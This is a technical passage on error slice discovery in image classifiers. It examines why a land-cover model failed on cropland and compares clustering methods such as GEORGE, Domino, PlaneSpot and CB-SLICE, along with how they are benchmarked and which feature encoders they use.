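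These differences affect accuracy. In another experiment, Roscher and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on six of the regions and tested it on the seventh. Accuracy ranged from 25.93% to 81.11%, depending on which region they held out. Some of that variation must come from the mix of classes, because a region that is mostly water or forest is easier to classify than one divided among several kinds of low vegetation.

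Hu and colleagues compared the effects of continent and season by training a separate network on each continent and each season. In these data, accuracy depended on the continent but hardly on the season. Their table and text give different figures for Europe, so the averages here leave out the network trained there. The other five continental networks averaged 66% accuracy on their own continent and 51% on the others. The four seasonal networks averaged 54% both on their own season and on the others.

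Hu and colleagues' results don't rule out a seasonal explanation for the cropland errors, because the study merged cropland and natural grassland into one class. If a network mistook a wheat field for a meadow, the error would not have been counted. The labels were also coarse, since they came from maps with a resolution of 500 metres, and accuracy varied widely from scene to scene. The results are good evidence that land-cover models lose accuracy on new continents, but they can't show how often a change of season causes a model to mistake cropland for grassland.

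To separate the effects of season and place, an analyst needs images of the same fields at different times of year. SEN12MS covers all four seasons but samples them at different locations, as Koßmann, Brack and Wilhelm (2022) point out in *SeasoNet*. Their own collection has images from every season for 181,480 locations in Germany. An analyst could cluster those images and check whether the same fields move from one slice to another during the year. If they did, and accuracy fell when they moved, place could not be the reason. Because every location is in Germany, this test would reveal little about climate.

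### Was the failing slice unfamiliar to the classifier?

A random split makes it unlikely that the model failed on the cropland slice because the training data had too little of that region or season. Of the 6,114 patches, 4,000 (65%) were used for training. A test patch away from the edge of its scene has eight neighbours, about five of which, on average, would be training patches. The chance that none would be is about 1 in 5,000. Neighbouring patches show the same landscape on the same date, and a large field may continue from one into the next.

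A random split normally makes a test too easy, a problem covered in a later section, but here it makes an accuracy of 10% more surprising. The classifier would have trained on many patches from the same region and season as the failing slice, including cropland next to the fields it got wrong. The better explanation is that cropland and grassland look alike within the same scene, so familiarity with the scene doesn't help.

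Roscher and colleagues may have tested on the contest's official validation set and split only the remaining patches at random. According to *A deep multiple instance learning approach based on coarse labels* (2025), the contest's own division has 986 validation patches and 5,128 test patches. Roscher and colleagues also tested on 986 patches, and their other two sets, of 4,000 and 1,128, add up to 5,128. *Not every day is a sunny day* (2025) trains on the contest's 5,128 test patches and tests on the 986 validation patches, and notes that earlier studies did the same. However, Roscher and colleagues describe a random partition, and the matching sizes don't prove otherwise.

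The distinction matters because the two official sets seem to differ. The team that won the second part of the contest found that grassland and wetlands were distributed quite differently in them, and left out the detailed labels for both classes in training. Another team fitted a network to the validation images, and it scored 70.4% on those images and 48.4% on the test images. Part of that drop is expected when a network is tested on images it was not fitted to. But if the 986 test patches did come from the official validation set, the misclassified cropland may have been of a kind that was rare in training. The training grassland may also have resembled that cropland more closely than the training cropland did. In that case, training on more cropland of that kind would probably help, but it would help much less if the two classes looked the same in every band.

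### Mixed patches

Labeling a whole patch by its most common class creates another possible source of error. With eight classes, that class may cover only a little over an eighth of the pixels. If a patch is 30% cropland and 28% grassland, with forest, houses and water on the rest, its label is "cropland". A classifier that predicts "grassland" is then counted as wrong because of a difference of 2% of the pixels.

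*Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation of Satellite Images for Land Cover Mapping* (2020) notes that patches in the contest data tend to contain either a single class or more than five. K-means could easily separate these two kinds. One slice would contain wide, uninterrupted fields, which are easy to recognise, and the other a mix of fields, meadows and villages. The slices might also appear to differ in climate, because field size varies by country.

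Roscher and colleagues checked label quality with confident learning, a method that looks for training labels that a classifier's predictions contradict. It flagged 123 of the 4,000 training patches, some of which contained several classes. Among patches labelled "urban", the estimated label quality tended to fall as the share of urban pixels fell.

The mix of cropland and grassland within patches doesn't easily explain an accuracy as low as 10% on its own. If the two covered nearly equal areas, a classifier with no bias towards either label should be right about half the time. To be wrong nine times in ten, it would have to be biased towards "grassland" in these patches, perhaps because the cropland in them was green or because similar training patches had mostly been labelled "grassland".

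### Wrong labels

The classifier may also have been right and the labels wrong. Nobody visited the fields to label them. For each scene, the organisers picked sample points by hand and trained a random forest to label all the other pixels. They then inspected the map, added more points and repeated this until the map stopped improving. The random forest used the same Sentinel-2 bands that the patches contain, together with radar data, older land-cover maps and each pixel's coordinates. Where cropland and grassland looked alike on the day of the image, the random forest had much the same difficulty telling them apart as the classifier did.

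Robinson and colleagues report that an inspector checked the labels at more than 500 random points against detailed aerial photographs and agreed with 82.4% of them overall. Cropland was among the less accurate classes, partly because of confusion between grassland and cropland. The inspector could also be mistaken, since a photograph taken on another date may show a field in a different state.

Scattered errors in single pixels would rarely change the most common class in a patch. An error that covered a whole district could, and this is a realistic possibility because one random forest labelled the entire scene and used position as an input. But for wrong labels alone to explain the failing slice, nearly nine tenths of its patches would have to be mislabelled, so the errors would have to be extremely concentrated. A random split makes this even less likely, because if the organisers' map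 labelled every meadow in a district as cropland, most of those meadows would be in the training set, and the classifier would have learned to repeat the mistake and scored well. Wrong labels are more plausible as the main cause if they vary erratically within a scene, or if the test patches came from places that the training set didn't cover.

### Tables that would separate the explanations

The tables below divide the cropland test patches by slice and one other attribute. Each cell gives the number of patches and the accuracy.

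| Explanation | What to set against the slices | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Scene | Each scene falls almost wholly in one slice, and accuracy follows the scene |
| Season | Image date | Patches of the same place change slice and accuracy with the date |
| Mixed patches | Share of cropland pixels, and of grassland pixels | The failing slice has little cropland per patch, and accuracy rises with the share |
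| Wrong labels | A new label from someone who has not seen the old one | Most patches in the failing slice turn out to be grassland |

The pixel shares would be the easiest to tabulate, because the contest supplies a label for every pixel. Roscher and colleagues could also have made the table of regions, since they divided the same patches by region in their first experiment. Other researchers may find it harder. *Lens* (2026) uses a public copy of the contest's 5,128 test patches that no longer contains their geographic coordinates. The organisers withheld locations during the contest so that nobody could label the images by hand. Dates are lost just as easily, although *SatImNet* (Syrris, Pesek and Soille, 2020) calls the time of an image crucial information for any use that depends on the seasons.

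The most informative scene in the table would be one with cropland in both slices. Suppose the Black Forest contributed 20 patches to each slice, and accuracy on those patches was still near 100% in the good slice and 10% in the bad one. Region, climate and season could not explain that difference, because all 40 patches would share them. The analyst would then examine the type of crop, the mixture of land in each patch and the labels. If each scene instead fell entirely in one slice, the table would confirm that the slices were groups of regions, but it would not separate the effects of season and climate. Only new images of the same places at other times of year could do that.

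## Do later clustering methods find real subgroups more often?

K-means can miss a small group even when a clear gap separates it from the other points. For example, 100 points might be spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 10, with four more at 13. Most people dividing these into two clusters would put the four points in their own cluster. That division has a total squared distance J of about 833, all from the spread of the 100 points around their mean at 5. Cutting the long group in half and adding the four points to the right-hand half lowers J to about 320, so k-means favours that division.

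Suppose the classifier gets the four images wrong and the other 100 right. The left slice then has an accuracy of 100%, the right slice 93% (50 out of 54), and the whole class 96%. Few analysts would investigate a slice less than 4 points below the class average, yet this one contains a group with an accuracy of zero.

A wider gap doesn't help much. Isolating the four points gives the lower J only if they lie near 21, which is farther from the edge of the long group than that group is wide. Raising k works sooner, although with k = 3 the best division still leaves the four points attached to their neighbours. With k = 4, the best division isolates them but also cuts the long group into three arbitrary pieces.

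### Over-clustering and filtering

Sohoni and colleagues ran into this problem while developing GEORGE, a method they first published in 2020. They tried k-means and Gaussian mixtures, which replace the round clusters of k-means with bell-shaped clouds of different widths and give each point a probability of belonging to each cloud. When they inspected the results by eye, they saw that both methods often missed smaller clusters, even well-separated ones. They most needed to find these clusters because they often corresponded to rare subgroups on which the model had low accuracy.

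GEORGE reduces each of the tested classifier's feature vectors to one or two numbers, usually with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together when it lays them out on a plane. Otherwise it uses a single number, the "loss component", which measures how far a vector lies on the right or wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary. It then clusters each class with every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the clustering with the highest average silhouette score.

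The next technique is over-clustering, which divides the data into more clusters than they seem to contain. GEORGE splits each cluster into five pieces. A piece becomes a separate cluster only if it exceeds a minimum size and its points have a higher silhouette score than in the original clustering. The other pieces rejoin their parent cluster. Without this filter, some of the extra clusters would arise by chance, and the lowest accuracy among them would be misleadingly low and would change from run to run.

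The study tested GEORGE on four collections with labelled subgroups. Waterbirds consists of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land or water, with 95% of the birds on the matching background. The other three contain celebrity faces, sorted into blond and not blond; skin lesions; and handwritten digits, sorted into those below five and the rest, with 95% of the eights removed. For each weak subgroup, the table gives the cluster that best matched it in the training images. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that is in the cluster. The stated share of runs reached at least the precision and recall shown.

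| Subgroup | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% | 100% |
| Benign lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 99% | 59% | 100% |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% | 70% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% | 100% |

Most of the clusters captured nearly all of their subgroup, but some contained far more images from outside it. A person who looked at ten images from the cluster for blond men might see only one or two men, and would be unlikely to work out what the model was getting wrong. Clustering feature vectors from a different network raised the precision for this subgroup to 93%.

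The Waterbirds and face results also provide no evidence about over-clustering, because GEORGE chose the loss component for both collections and doesn't over-cluster vectors that consist of a single number. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that clustering by this number amounts to picking out the examples the network got wrong or nearly wrong. The approach worked to some extent because the rare subgroups had far more errors.

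Someone who has no subgroup labels can use the accuracy of the worst cluster as an estimate of the accuracy of the worst subgroup. The study compared the two for an ordinarily trained network:

| Test data | Overall | Worst cluster | Worst labelled subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| Faces | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Digits | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| Skin lesions (AUC) | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.875 |

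In every row, the worst cluster is a much better guide than the overall score. For Waterbirds, it shows a performance gap of about 20 points, while the true gap is 34. The gap is probably underestimated because the cluster had low precision, as it included many birds that the network labelled correctly.

For the digits, the estimate was slightly too low because GEORGE had found a subgroup that nobody had labelled. In 60% of runs it split the sevens into two clusters, one of which contained sevens written with a bar through the stem. The network's accuracy on these was below 90%.

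### Domino's mixture model

Error-aware clustering gives the algorithm the classifier's predictions or errors along with the feature vectors. The obvious way is to add each example's loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, as one more coordinate and run an ordinary clustering algorithm. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues found in *Domino* (2022) that this often failed, probably because the hundreds of other coordinates outweighed the loss.

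Their own method, also called Domino, is a Gaussian mixture in which each slice has a typical position in latent space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predicted labels. Fitting it means finding the slices that make the following quantity, the log-likelihood, as large as possible:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ pⱼ × N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Cⱼ) × qⱼ(yᵢ)^γ × rⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ

- The first sum runs over the examples i, and the second over the slices j.
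- pⱼ is the share of all examples that belong to slice j.
- zᵢ is the feature vector of example i, and N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Cⱼ) is the height at zᵢ of a bell-shaped cloud with mean μⱼ and covariance Cⱼ. Domino allows the cloud a different width along each coordinate.
- yᵢ is the true label of example i, and qⱼ(yᵢ) is the share of slice j with that true label.
- ŷᵢ is the label the classifier gave, and rⱼ(ŷᵢ) is the share of slice j to which the classifier gave that label.
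- γ is a weight that the analyst chooses.

The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, resembles k-means. It alternates between calculating the probability that each example belongs to each slice and re-estimating each slice from its probable members.

At γ = 0 the two label terms equal 1 whatever the labels are, and Domino becomes an ordinary Gaussian mixture that ignores errors. To see the effect of raising γ, take a photograph of a dog that the classifier labelled "wolf", and two equally large slices that contain only dogs. The photograph's feature vector fits slice A 20 times better than slice B. The classifier labelled 10% of slice A "wolf", and 50% of slice B. The odds in favour of slice A are then 20 × (0.1/0.5)^γ:

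| γ | Odds | Photograph joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 for A | A |
| 1 | 4 to 1 for A | A |
| 2 | 1.25 to 1 for B | B |
| 10 | about 490,000 to 1 for B | B |

A large γ therefore produces slices whose members share the same type of error but may have little else in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. They advise lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them.

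A weight of 10 is less extreme than it looks in the table. Domino shortens long feature vectors to 128 numbers, and the height of the cloud is a product with one factor for each number. If every factor were only 1.2 times larger for slice A, the product would be more than ten billion times larger, and the photograph would stay in A even at γ = 10.

Domino also starts from slices in which nearly all the examples come from one cell of the confusion matrix, because starting from k-means led to slices that mixed different kinds of error. It fits 25 slices and returns those in which the mix of predicted labels differs most from the mix of true labels.

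The accuracy of an error-aware slice can be misleading, because it depends partly on how the algorithm formed the slice. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a classifier that is right about 90% of zebras photographed with people. If an algorithm returned only the other 10%, the classifier would appear to have zero accuracy on such photographs. K-means avoids this problem because it doesn't use the classifier's errors to group images.

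### Spotlight, PlaneSpot and MCSD

Spotlight, a 2021 method that partly inspired Domino, searches for one region of high loss at a time rather than dividing up the whole dataset. As Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm moves a round region through latent space to where the average loss is highest, then repeats the search to find more. A minimum size, usually 2% of the data, stops the region from shrinking onto a few bad mistakes. The loss measures only how wrong a prediction was, so one region can combine missed collapsed lungs with false alarms.

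PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, is closer to the procedure used on the cropland images because it works within one class. It reduces the tested classifier's feature vectors to two coordinates with scvis, a program written to identify cell types in genetic data. It then adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by an adjustable weight, and fits a Gaussian mixture. The Bayesian information criterion sets the number of clusters. PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a cluster with 30 errors in 60 images (a score of 15) comes before one with 5 errors in 5 (a score of 5). Using a single coordinate for the errors is more promising here than it was for Eyuboglu and colleagues, because it is one of three coordinates instead of one of hundreds.

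MCSD (error slice discovery via manifold compactness), from 2025, builds on the search for regions of high loss. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) describe it as adding a constraint that keeps each slice compact. A manifold is a curved surface on which the data lie, and a slice can be compact along that surface even if it is too long or bent for a round cloud to fit.

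### How researchers score the methods

To measure how often a method succeeds, researchers need a classifier with a weak subgroup that they already know. They can use subgroup labels that people have added to a dataset, or plant a weakness by altering the training data. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted three kinds:

- A rare subgroup makes up only 1% to 10% of its class in training.
- A correlation subgroup breaks a pattern that usually holds, such as collapsed lungs without drains when most have them.
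- A noisy-label subgroup has wrong training labels on 1% to 30% of its examples.

Researchers then run the method without the subgroup labels and compare its slices with the known subgroup. The most common score is precision at 10. They take the ten examples that belong most clearly to each slice, calculate the fraction that come from the subgroup, and keep the highest fraction. If eight of the ten examples in the best slice come from the subgroup, the score is 0.8. This approximates what a person would see by looking at a few typical images, but it ignores the rest of the slice, so a slice of 500 images could score 1.0 with only ten members of the subgroup.

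Plumb and colleagues also measure the share of the subgroup that a method recovers. They first keep the slices that consist mostly of the subgroup, say at least 80%. They then pool these slices and calculate

share recovered = (members of the subgroup in the pooled slices) / (all members of the subgroup)

Suppose a test set contains 50 images of dogs in snow. One slice has 25 images, of which 22 show dogs in snow, and another has 22, of which 20 do. A third has 60 images, including the remaining 8 dogs in snow. The first two slices pass the 80% test and the third doesn't, so the method has recovered 42 of the 50 images, or 84%. Pooling the slices that pass is fair to a method that splits a subgroup in two, since a person could recognise both halves.

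The discovery rate is the share of known subgroups for which a method recovers more than a set fraction of the images. The false discovery rate is the share of the method's slices in which no known weak subgroup makes up most of the images.

### Domino's 1,235 trials

Eyuboglu and colleagues assembled 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a trained network and at least one known weak subgroup. Of these, 984 used ordinary photographs, 221 chest X-rays and 30 recordings of brain activity. They included a combination only if the network's accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the subgroup than on the other examples.

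Domino identified the subgroup in 36% of the trials, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, according to the study. So the best method in the comparison still missed the subgroup in nearly two thirds of the trials, although each subgroup was a real weakness of the network and matched a named concept.

Part of the improvement came from the feature vectors, which the next section discusses. To isolate the effect of the clustering, Eyuboglu and colleagues gave every method the same vectors. On rare and noisy-label subgroups in photographs, Domino's average precision at 10 was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best method.

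On correlation subgroups in photographs, however, Domino did worse than a method that uses no clustering and treats each cell of the confusion matrix as a slice. An invented example shows how this can work. Of 1,000 collapsed lungs, 800 have a chest drain. The detector finds 95% of those and half of the 200 without a drain. It therefore misses 40 lungs with drains and 100 without, so 71% of the images in the "missed" cell show no drain, which anyone looking through them would probably notice.

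The same cell is much less useful when the weak subgroup is rare. If 20 of the 1,000 lungs were in the subgroup, and the detector missed half of those and 5% of the rest, the cell would contain 10 images from the subgroup and 49 others. Clustering is worth doing when, as here, the weak subgroup accounts for a minority of the errors.

Correlation subgroups made up 706 of the 1,235 trials, or 57%. An analyst who suspects a shortcut like the chest drain should therefore first look through the cells of the confusion matrix, which takes no extra computation.

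### What makes a subgroup hard to find

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a test with artificial images, to learn why methods fail. The images show coloured shapes, and the classifier has to detect a square. Each weak subgroup, or "blindspot", is a combination of five to seven features, such as an orange striped square with text on a speckled background. The researchers mislabelled every training image in a blindspot. The trained networks' accuracy was near zero inside the blindspots and 99% outside them, so they had no other weak subgroups.

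They ran four methods on 100 such networks, then on networks trained with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The fourth method, Barlow, fits a decision tree to features from a separate network. For the artificial images, at least 80% of a slice had to belong to a blindspot, and a method had to recover at least 80% of the blindspot. For the photographs, both thresholds were 50%.

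| Method | Discovery rate, artificial images | False discovery rate, artificial images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Every method did much worse on photographs, despite the looser thresholds. Even PlaneSpot found fewer than half of the blindspots. Spotlight beat Domino on artificial images but was far behind it on photographs, partly because Domino used feature vectors that suit photographs better than drawings of squares.

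Several things made blindspots harder to find, including the presence of other blindspots. As the number in a network rose from one to three, discovery rates fell and false discoveries became more common. Many failures occurred because a method merged two or three blindspots into one slice. This suggests that tests with a single planted weakness, including most before SpotCheck, were too optimistic, since a real classifier can easily have several.

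Narrow blindspots were harder to find than broad ones. Each extra feature in a blindspot's definition roughly halves the number of images that fit, so a blindspot with seven features has about a quarter as many images as one with five. On the artificial images, every method except Spotlight found fewer of the narrow blindspots. On photographs, all four methods did worse on blindspots defined by pairs of objects, such as elephants with people, than on those defined by single objects, such as zebras. The four points at 13 illustrate this difficulty, which the newer methods have only partly overcome.

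All four methods were also less likely to find a blindspot that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. The results varied with each method's settings too. For example, two settings of Spotlight had nearly the same average score but differed clearly in how well they found broad and narrow blindspots. There may be no single setting that finds every weak subgroup in a classifier, which is a reason to run a method several times with different settings.

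### Clustering predicted concepts

A 2026 comparison by Konforti and colleagues includes plain k-means alongside Spotlight, GEORGE and Domino. Their own method, CB-SLICE, works only with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "black bill" or "medium size", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Class errors usually start with concept errors, so CB-SLICE clusters the predicted concepts.

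The method first selects the concepts that affect the class most. For a concept that the network predicts with probability c, it calculates

T = (1 − c) × D(y₀, y) + c × D(y₁, y)

Here y is the network's original class probabilities, and y₀ and y₁ are its class probabilities with the concept set to absent and present, respectively. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE averages T over the misclassified examples of each class and keeps the ten concepts with the highest values.

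It then fits a Gaussian mixture to only the misclassified examples, using the logit of each selected concept, log(c/(1 − c)), as a coordinate. Two extra terms in the fitting favor slices whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. These terms serve the same purpose as the true and predicted class labels in Domino.

Konforti and colleagues used four collections, each with two known weak subgroups. The GEORGE study also used two of them, Waterbirds and the celebrity faces (CelebA), but Konforti's networks sorted the faces by sex. In MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, and the weak subgroups are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In MNIST-Sum, the network adds two handwritten digits. One weak subgroup is pairs of twos, which are rare. The other is grey pairs of ones, because 90% of pairs of ones are red.

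The table gives the results for concept bottleneck models trained in two stages. The first number in each cell is precision at 10, and the second is purity, the share of the whole matching slice that belongs to the subgroup. HiBug2 checks combinations of up to three concepts and keeps those with below-average accuracy, so it is not a clustering method.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
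|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

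CB-SLICE has the highest purity in every column and the highest precision at 10 in all but MetaShift, where it ties with GEORGE. On ordinary networks, to which CB-SLICE doesn't apply, precision at 10 ranged from 0.44 to 0.75 for Domino, from 0.33 to 0.64 for GEORGE and from 0.05 to 0.20 for k-means.

These figures are a poor guide to how k-means performs in the procedure described earlier, which runs it within each class. The study doesn't say that it did this. The low scores for k-means are also partly a result of a small k. Selecting k by silhouette score gave very few clusters, only four for the 3,696 validation images in Waterbirds. The two weak subgroups there have 155 and 44 images. If the four clusters were equally large, a cluster that contained a whole subgroup would have a purity of only 0.17 for the larger subgroup and 0.05 for the smaller.

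CB-SLICE also had two advantages. Its list of concepts included the attributes that define the known subgroups, such as "lake" and "forest" for Waterbirds and "red" for the digits. Someone who can list the right concept beforehand has already done much of the work of discovery. (HiBug2 had the same advantage, since it received the true concept labels.)

CB-SLICE's second advantage is that it discards every correctly classified image before clustering, which Konforti and colleagues suggest is the likely reason for its lead. The study's group sizes and accuracies give an idea of how much this matters. In Waterbirds, the network misclassified about 31 landbirds, 28 of them on water, and about 84 waterbirds, 23 of them on land. Sorting these errors by true class alone would give two slices with purities of 0.90 and 0.27, an average of 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.61 for MetaShift and 0.66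 for MNIST-Sum. CB-SLICE beats these averages on all three datasets. The only other method in the table to beat any of them is GEORGE, on MetaShift. Konforti and colleagues didn't include this baseline, which is much the same as the one that beat Domino on correlation subgroups.

Discarding the correctly classified images leaves slices that contain only errors, so their accuracy is not meaningful. An analyst can see what some of the mistakes have in common, but can't tell whether the classifier fails on 90% of such images or 5% without also collecting and counting similar images that it got right.

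### Subgroups that nobody listed

All these scores depend on a list of known subgroups, so finding a real weakness that isn't on the list counts as a failure. The sevens with a bar that GEORGE found would have counted against it. To try to avoid this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted subgroup were random, so that there was nothing else to find. Scores were often higher on these simulated classifiers than on trained networks. Some of the apparent failures on trained networks may have been real weaknesses missing from the list, but the planted weaknesses were also more severe in the simulations, which could also explain the higher scores.

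For the same reason, nobody can calculate a false discovery rate for an ordinary network trained on photographs. A slice that matches nothing on the list may be meaningless or may be the most important result. CB-SLICE produced one such slice, in which the network misread a right-hand 3 as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. Konforti and colleagues could judge these slices only by looking at examples and their concepts, so the study has no figure for how many were real.

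Planted weaknesses may also differ from those that arise naturally. Plumb and colleagues created theirs with wrong training labels, and they say they don't know whether this affects the results. A network that has learned to call every orange striped square "no square" fails abruptly and almost totally on those squares. The hip-fracture detector's performance dropped by only about 8 points on subtle fractures, which would have been too small a drop to count as a weakness in Domino's trials.

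The need to choose settings is another reason to expect less from these methods in practice. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 artificial datasets whose blindspots they knew. An analyst with an unlabelled test set has to choose γ, the number of clusters and the minimum slice size without knowing which values would reveal the weak subgroup.

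## Which feature vectors should be clustered?

The feature vectors can come from the classifier under test, taken from the last layer before its output, or from a separate encoder. The cropland study used an encoder trained on unlabelled satellite images. Other encoders are trained to classify a different and usually much larger collection of photographs, such as BiT (Big Transfer), or trained on images with captions, such as CLIP. The same test images can fall into quite different slices depending on which network produces the vectors.

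### What an accuracy gap implies

Subgroups with different accuracies must differ in the classifier's own feature vectors, as Sohoni and colleagues pointed out. Total variation distance shows by how much. If the vectors of two subgroups have distributions P and Q, it is

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

where A can be any region of latent space, and P(A) is the share of the first subgroup whose vectors lie in A. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

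Now let both subgroups belong to the class "dog". The classifier's final step uses only the feature vector, so there is a fixed region R of latent space in which its answer is "dog". The accuracies of the two subgroups are therefore P(R) and Q(R), and

|a₁ − a₂| = |P(R) − Q(R)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

because R is one of the regions that A can be.

In the first example, the classifier is 96% accurate on dogs on grass and 40% accurate on dogs in snow, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' feature vectors must be at least 0.56. If the groups are mixed equally, the best rule for guessing an image's group from its vector is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is at least 78% here. Guessing "grass" when the classifier is right and "snow" when it is wrong achieves 78%.

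An appendix to the GEORGE study applies this rule to two subgroups of equal size with accuracies of 90% and 60%. The more accurate subgroup accounts for 60% of the correctly classified examples, and the less accurate one accounts for 80% of the errors. The result is much less encouraging when the less accurate subgroup is rare. If it made up 5% of the class, with the same accuracies, it would account for only 17% of the errors.

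The bound is a weaker argument for the last layer than it seems, because the pixels also determine the classifier's label, so the same two-line proof works for raw images. The last layer's advantage is that R has a simple, flat-sided shape there and the network has already discarded much of what doesn't affect the label.

No such bound applies to a separate encoder. Suppose two kinds of field differ only in the near-infrared light they reflect. An encoder that receives only the red, green and blue bands would give both kinds the same vectors, even if a classifier that receives all the bands got one kind right and the other wrong.

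### Separable groups that k-means misses

The converse of the bound is false, because two groups can be far apart and both still lie inside R. In the skin-lesion data, Sohoni and colleagues found that benign images with a coloured patch often split further by patch colour, although the patch made all of them easy to classify. A clear division in latent space may therefore be unrelated to errors.

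K-means can also miss completely separate groups when neither is small. Suppose each vector has two coordinates and a class consists of two equally large subgroups. The first coordinate ranges evenly from −10 to 10 in both subgroups. The second is 1 throughout one subgroup and −1 throughout the other, and the classifier is right only when the second coordinate is positive. The total variation distance between the subgroups is 1, and the classifier's accuracies on them are 100% and 0%.

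Dividing this class into its subgroups leaves an average squared distance of 33.3 from the cluster means, all of it from the first coordinate. Cutting the class in the middle of the first coordinate leaves 9.3, so k-means with k = 2 makes that cut. Each cluster then contains half of each subgroup and has an accuracy of 50%. This extreme case is unlikely in a trained classifier, because training tends to spread the vectors along the directions that decide the label. But a milder version can hide a subgroup that differs from the rest of its class in a small detail.

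The classifier's design also affects how well its feature vectors cluster. Sohoni and colleagues trained two small networks to tell the digits below five from the rest. The convolutional network, which looks for local patterns across the image, placed each digit below five in a clearly separate cluster, although it had never received labels for the individual digits. In the network without convolutions, the digits were much more mixed.

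### Slices made by the decision boundary

The main objection to clustering a classifier's own features is that the classifier's decision boundary cuts through the same space. Suppose a classifier reduces each photograph to one score and labels the photograph "dog" if the score is positive. The scores of the dogs in the test set are spread evenly from −2 to 8, so the class accuracy is 80%. Dogs with similar scores have nothing else in common.

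With k = 2, k-means cuts the range at 3, and the slices have accuracies of 60% and 100%. With k = 5, it cuts at 0, 2, 4 and 6, so one slice has an accuracy of 0% and the other four have 100%. The failing slice is only a list of the classifier's mistakes, even though it looks like a discovery.

Real feature vectors have hundreds of coordinates, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. GEORGE's loss component is a score of this kind, and that helps explain why GEORGE's clusters for the rare birds and blond men contained so many other images.

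A separate encoder avoids this problem because it doesn't use the classifier's decision boundary. The accuracies of 100% and 10% on cropland came from a separate encoder, so the decision boundary alone can't explain them.

An outside encoder may not capture the image features that affect the classifier's output. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues also object, in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), that relying on an outside encoder limits a method to data types that have a good encoder. CLIP, for example, is of little use for sound recordings.

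### Tests of outside encoders

To measure the effect of the vectors, Eyuboglu and colleagues changed Domino's encoder but kept its mixture model fixed. On photographs, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the tested classifiers' own features by nearly 15 points in average precision at 10. The difference was much smaller for correlation subgroups, on which a classifier fails because it relies on a misleading cue. This makes sense, since a classifier can't rely on a cue that its feature vectors don't represent. On chest X-rays, the classifiers' own features did worst on rare and noisy-label subgroups but were competitive on correlation subgroups.

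The 15-point difference probably overstates the advantage of outside encoders for many current classifiers. The test used ResNet-18 classifiers trained from random weights for only ten passes through the data, while CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images. A classifier adapted from a large pretrained network would start with much richer features.

The same study compared encoders on simulated classifiers, which have no features of their own. On photographs, average precision at 10 was 0.57 with CLIP, about 0.48 with BiT and about 0.34 with an untrained network. On chest X-rays, it was 0.77 with ConVIRT, an encoder trained on X-rays and their written reports, and 0.70 with BiT. Some of ConVIRT's lead may come from training on X-rays from the same hospital as the test images, though from different patients, rather than from the reports.

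The GEORGE study has evidence for both sides. Replacing the network's own features with BiT's raised the precision of the cluster for blond men from 14% to 93% but lowered its recall from 88% to 68%. It also brought the accuracy of the worst cluster closer to the true worst-subgroup accuracy of 40.3%, from 56.7% with the network's own features to 33.9% with BiT. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, because GEORGE reduced the network's own features to a single number, the loss component, but kept all 2,048 dimensions of the BiT vectors.

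On the other three collections, the network's own features identified the weak subgroups better. With BiT, the rare eights never formed a cluster of their own. This may be because BiT learned from photographs, where a person's sex is easier to see than the difference between an eight and a nine. Its clusters separated men from women among the faces that weren't blond with about 95% accuracy. But BiT's training on photographs doesn't explain the result on Waterbirds, which is also made from photographs.

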